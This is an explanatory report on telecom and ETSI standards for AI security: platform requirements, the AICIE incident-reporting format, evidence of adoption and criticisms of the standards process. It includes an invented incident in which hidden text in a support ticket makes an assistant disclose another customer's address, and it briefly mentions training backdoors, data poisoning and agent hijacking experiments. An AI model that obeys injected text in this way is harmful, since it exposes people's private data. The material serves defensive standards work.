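3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network specifications, began adding machine learning features in Release 17 of 5G, according to *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025). Its SA3 working group covers the security and privacy of these features, as Jain (2024) explained at an ETSI conference.

3GPP's *TR 33.738* (2023) is a study of narrower problems than ETSI's. These include how to store and share models securely and how to decide which analytics functions may join a federated learning group. Authorisation blocks malicious updates from unapproved functions, but an attacker who takes over an approved one could still send them. An early draft of 3GPP's *TR 33.877* (2022) covers user privacy and data poisoning in radio networks, but its solutions section is a blank template.

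The O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry group that specifies open interfaces for radio networks, has mandatory requirements, and its summary of them lists 14 items for AI (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026). These include adversarial training, differential privacy, prevention of data poisoning and measures to disguise a model's energy use and response time. The summary gives no values, such as a maximum ε for differential privacy, and naming a method without them guarantees little. Adversarial training and differential privacy also reduce accuracy, so a supplier that applied them to every model could make the network worse.

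GSMA, the mobile operators' association, has guidelines on AI security (FS.49). According to GSMA's *Cybersecurity document library*, they cover risks and the measures operators should take, but only members can read them. GSMA's public *Mobile Telecommunications Security Landscape* (2026) treats generative AI and agents as an emerging security need.

### The platform under the model

TS 104 033 covers the computers that train and run models in data centres and at smaller sites closer to users. ETSI divides these computing platforms into hardware, basic software such as the operating system, and a layer of tools for AI applications. TS 104 033 contains requirements, unlike TR 104 051.

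| Matter | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | Secure boot | |
| Access | No open debugging ports after manufacture; no remote login with full privileges | |
| Models and data | Confidentiality in storage and transit | Checking that a model is unaltered before use |
| Shared AI chips | Separate resources and a fixed quota for each customer | Separation in hardware |
| Training | Detecting failures and resuming the work | |
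| Logs | Recording events that concern AI assets; restricting access | Protecting records from changes |
| Attacks through inputs | | Detecting adversarial examples and attempts to copy the model |
| Origin of the model | | Verifiable records of how it was trained |

During secure boot, each piece of start-up software checks the next one before running it, beginning with code that an attacker should not be able to change. If someone has altered the operating system, the check fails before the system can load a model.

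A platform that lets customers share a chip has to isolate them from one another. For example, if four customers each have a quota of 20 gigabytes on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, the platform has to stop each customer from exceeding the quota or using the others' share. ETSI recommends giving each customer separate parts of the hardware instead of letting them take turns on the same parts.

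The recovery requirement is harder to interpret. ETSI requires recovery "to the time point of system abnormality", which hourly saves cannot achieve if an assessor takes the words literally. If 10,000 chips save their progress every hour, a failure at a random moment destroys half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours. But ETSI also refers to shortening the recovery point objective, the amount of recent work an operator is willing to lose. That implies some loss is acceptable, though ETSI sets no maximum.

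A platform can meet all these requirements and still run an insecure model, because secure boot, encryption and hashes don't protect against a backdoor planted during training. ETSI recommends but does not require detecting attacks made through a model's inputs, and it sets no minimum detection rate.

The specification also looks unfinished in places. ETSI states that its baseline requirements for connected consumer devices apply to AI platforms too, but the table of where TS 104 033 addresses them has 11 of its 14 rows blank. An assessor cannot tell from the table how a data centre should meet a requirement written for products such as smart speakers. ETSI also says that the format for records of a model's origin needs more research before such records can be widely used.

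### Reporting AI incidents

ETSI's AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) is a common format for describing incidents and finding reports about them. *TS 104 158-1* (2026) lists the format's expected users as independent organisations that collect reports, governments with their own databases, and companies that deal with vulnerabilities in their AI products.

AICIE has no central database. Any organisation can publish a directory of databases, specifications and other directories, and anyone with access can copy it. Each entry needs only a format version, a type, a name, an address and a contact. A government can therefore keep its reports on its own servers while telling others that they exist. However, nobody is responsible for removing duplicates or checking that a report is true.

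A second document, TS 104 158-2, specifies the report itself. The table uses ETSI's fields to show part of a report on an invented incident.

| Field | Example | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Ticket assistant revealed a customer's address | Yes |
| Description | Text hidden in a ticket made the assistant include another customer's address in its reply | Yes |
| Relationship of the AI system to the incident | Direct cause | Yes |
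| Submitter | Operator's name and contact details; user of the AI system | Yes |
| Supporting material | Link to a log without personal data | Yes |
| Severity | Incident | Yes |
| Type of harm | Human or fundamental rights | Yes |
| Product and version | Name and version of the assistant | No |
| Date of first occurrence | 3 November 2026 | No |
| Country | Estonia | No |

A valid report can therefore leave out which product failed and when. This makes reporting easier for people who do not know these details or cannot disclose them. However, another operator using the same assistant might read the report without realising that they were at risk.

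Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that neither ordinary security reports nor general AI safety reports are sufficient for attacks on AI. *When it comes to AI incidents* makes a similar criticism of the OECD framework on which ETSI based its report format. A camera that misreads a shirt as a number plate has failed by accident, whereas an attack has a perpetrator who may use the same method again. ETSI lists a third part of AICIE for security incidents, but a search found no published copy.

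The published parts also contain errors that matter for a format meant for computers. The list of severity levels includes "incident" twice and omits "AI disaster", which ETSI defines in the first part. The machine-readable definition of a directory entry is missing a comma and a closing bracket, so ordinary software would reject it as printed. ETSI's example entry for its own directory still has "TBD" (to be determined) after the address.

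Companies may also have to report incidents in several formats. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has 29 criteria. ISO and IEC are turning the same framework into a standard, ISO/IEC 25870, whose working draft has 36 data elements, according to NIST. The European Commission has drafted its own template for the serious incidents that providers of high-risk AI must report under the AI Act. The shared OECD basis should make reports easier to convert, but an AICIE report does not replace the one the law requires.

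### Evidence of use

Most of the available evidence shows organisations publishing, adopting or recommending the documents rather than using them. ETSI's May 2026 article on EN 304 223 describes who took part and predicts lower compliance costs, but names no company that has applied the standard or saved money. ENISA's *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* (2024), a set of slides from a telecom security forum held that year, recommends standards from 3GPP, O-RAN and ETSI. Telecompetitor reports that a paper by AT&T and Ericsson recommends standardised interfaces as a consistent security baseline. Neither recommendation shows whether an operator has changed how it tests or buys AI.

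TS 104 033 and AICIE both cite ETSI's baseline requirements, but the same committee wrote all three documents, so these citations are weaker evidence of influence than a citation from another body would be. None of the seven references in O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 security update is to a document from ETSI's AI committee.

O-RAN's certification plans are the most concrete sign of use in telecoms, although they concern its own requirements. Operators asked for tests that outside laboratories could use to certify products. In 2025, O-RAN ALLIANCE set up a security assurance programme using GSMA's existing scheme for network equipment, and planned to develop test specifications for radio equipment and management software in 2026. The update does not specify which of the 14 AI items the tests will cover. A certificate would be evidence about a model only if the test report covered those items.

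Stronger evidence that EN 304 223 is being used would be a public tender that quotes its provisions, an audit report that names the version, or a survey of what companies changed in response. The survey would also show whether the standard made a difference, since a company may already have been doing what it requires.

### Criticisms of the process

The first complaint is that standards take too long. The last recorded change to TR 104 051 dates from January 2024, 17 months before publication. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI used in its agent hijacking experiments came out in those 17 months. For TS 104 033, ETSI adopted "without change" a threat analysis from its *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), which was more than three years old by then.

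Defenders of the standards can answer that good requirements outlast individual models. Secure boot and separation between customers are as useful for a new language model as for an old one, and TS 104 033 includes newer advice on isolating prompts from data. ETSI can also work faster. It told the ITU about its plan for AICIE in August 2025 (ETSI, 2025) and published the first two parts seven months later. But the errors in those parts suggest that working faster leads to more mistakes. It would be sensible to keep stable requirements in standards and publish attack methods in something updated as often as MITRE's ATLAS.

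Critics also worry that large companies dominate, because they can afford to send experts to meetings for years. The published documents do not show whose arguments prevailed, but they do show company contributions. Diagrams in TR 104 051 carry the copyright notice of InterDigital, which develops and licenses wireless technology. ETSI's first baseline specification also relied on company documents, which the European Standard no longer requires.

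ETSI replies that the work was open to groups with different interests. Governments, universities and companies contributed to EN 304 223, and ETSI consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries. The UK documents on which it was based had received comments from hundreds of organisations. The change to the references suggests that review can reduce companies' influence, but the number of participants does not show whose comments changed the text. Publishing each comment with the committee's response would let outsiders check this.

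In telecoms alone, an operator may have to compare overlapping texts from ETSI, 3GPP, O-RAN and GSMA. An expired IETF draft, *AI/ML security privacy implications* (2025), covered some of the same topics. 3GPP has so many activities of its own that it is drafting an inventory, *TR 22.850* (2025), which includes the terms that different working groups use.

Some overlap is useful, because a radio engineer and a bank need different advice. The bodies also reuse each other's work. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces O-RAN's text. But copies can fall behind the original. ETSI published version 9.1 in June 2025, and O-RAN had reached version 14.0 by February 2026, so a contract should name both the publisher and the version.

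The last criticism is that people have to pay for many of the texts or cannot get them at all. ISO and its national members sell most standards to finance their work, and they can argue that this makes them less dependent on sponsors. But each purchase adds to a small developer's compliance costs, and limited access makes it harder for outside researchers to spot mistakes. ETSI's documents are free, but they sometimes rely on ISO's. For example, TS 104 033 requires platforms to protect "AI related logs" and refers readers to ISO/IEC 24970 for the definition.

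GSMA's AI guidelines are available only to members, and non-members cannot buy them. Secrecy can be justified for details that would help someone attack a particular network, but it is harder to justify for general countermeasures because it prevents suppliers outside the association from implementing them.
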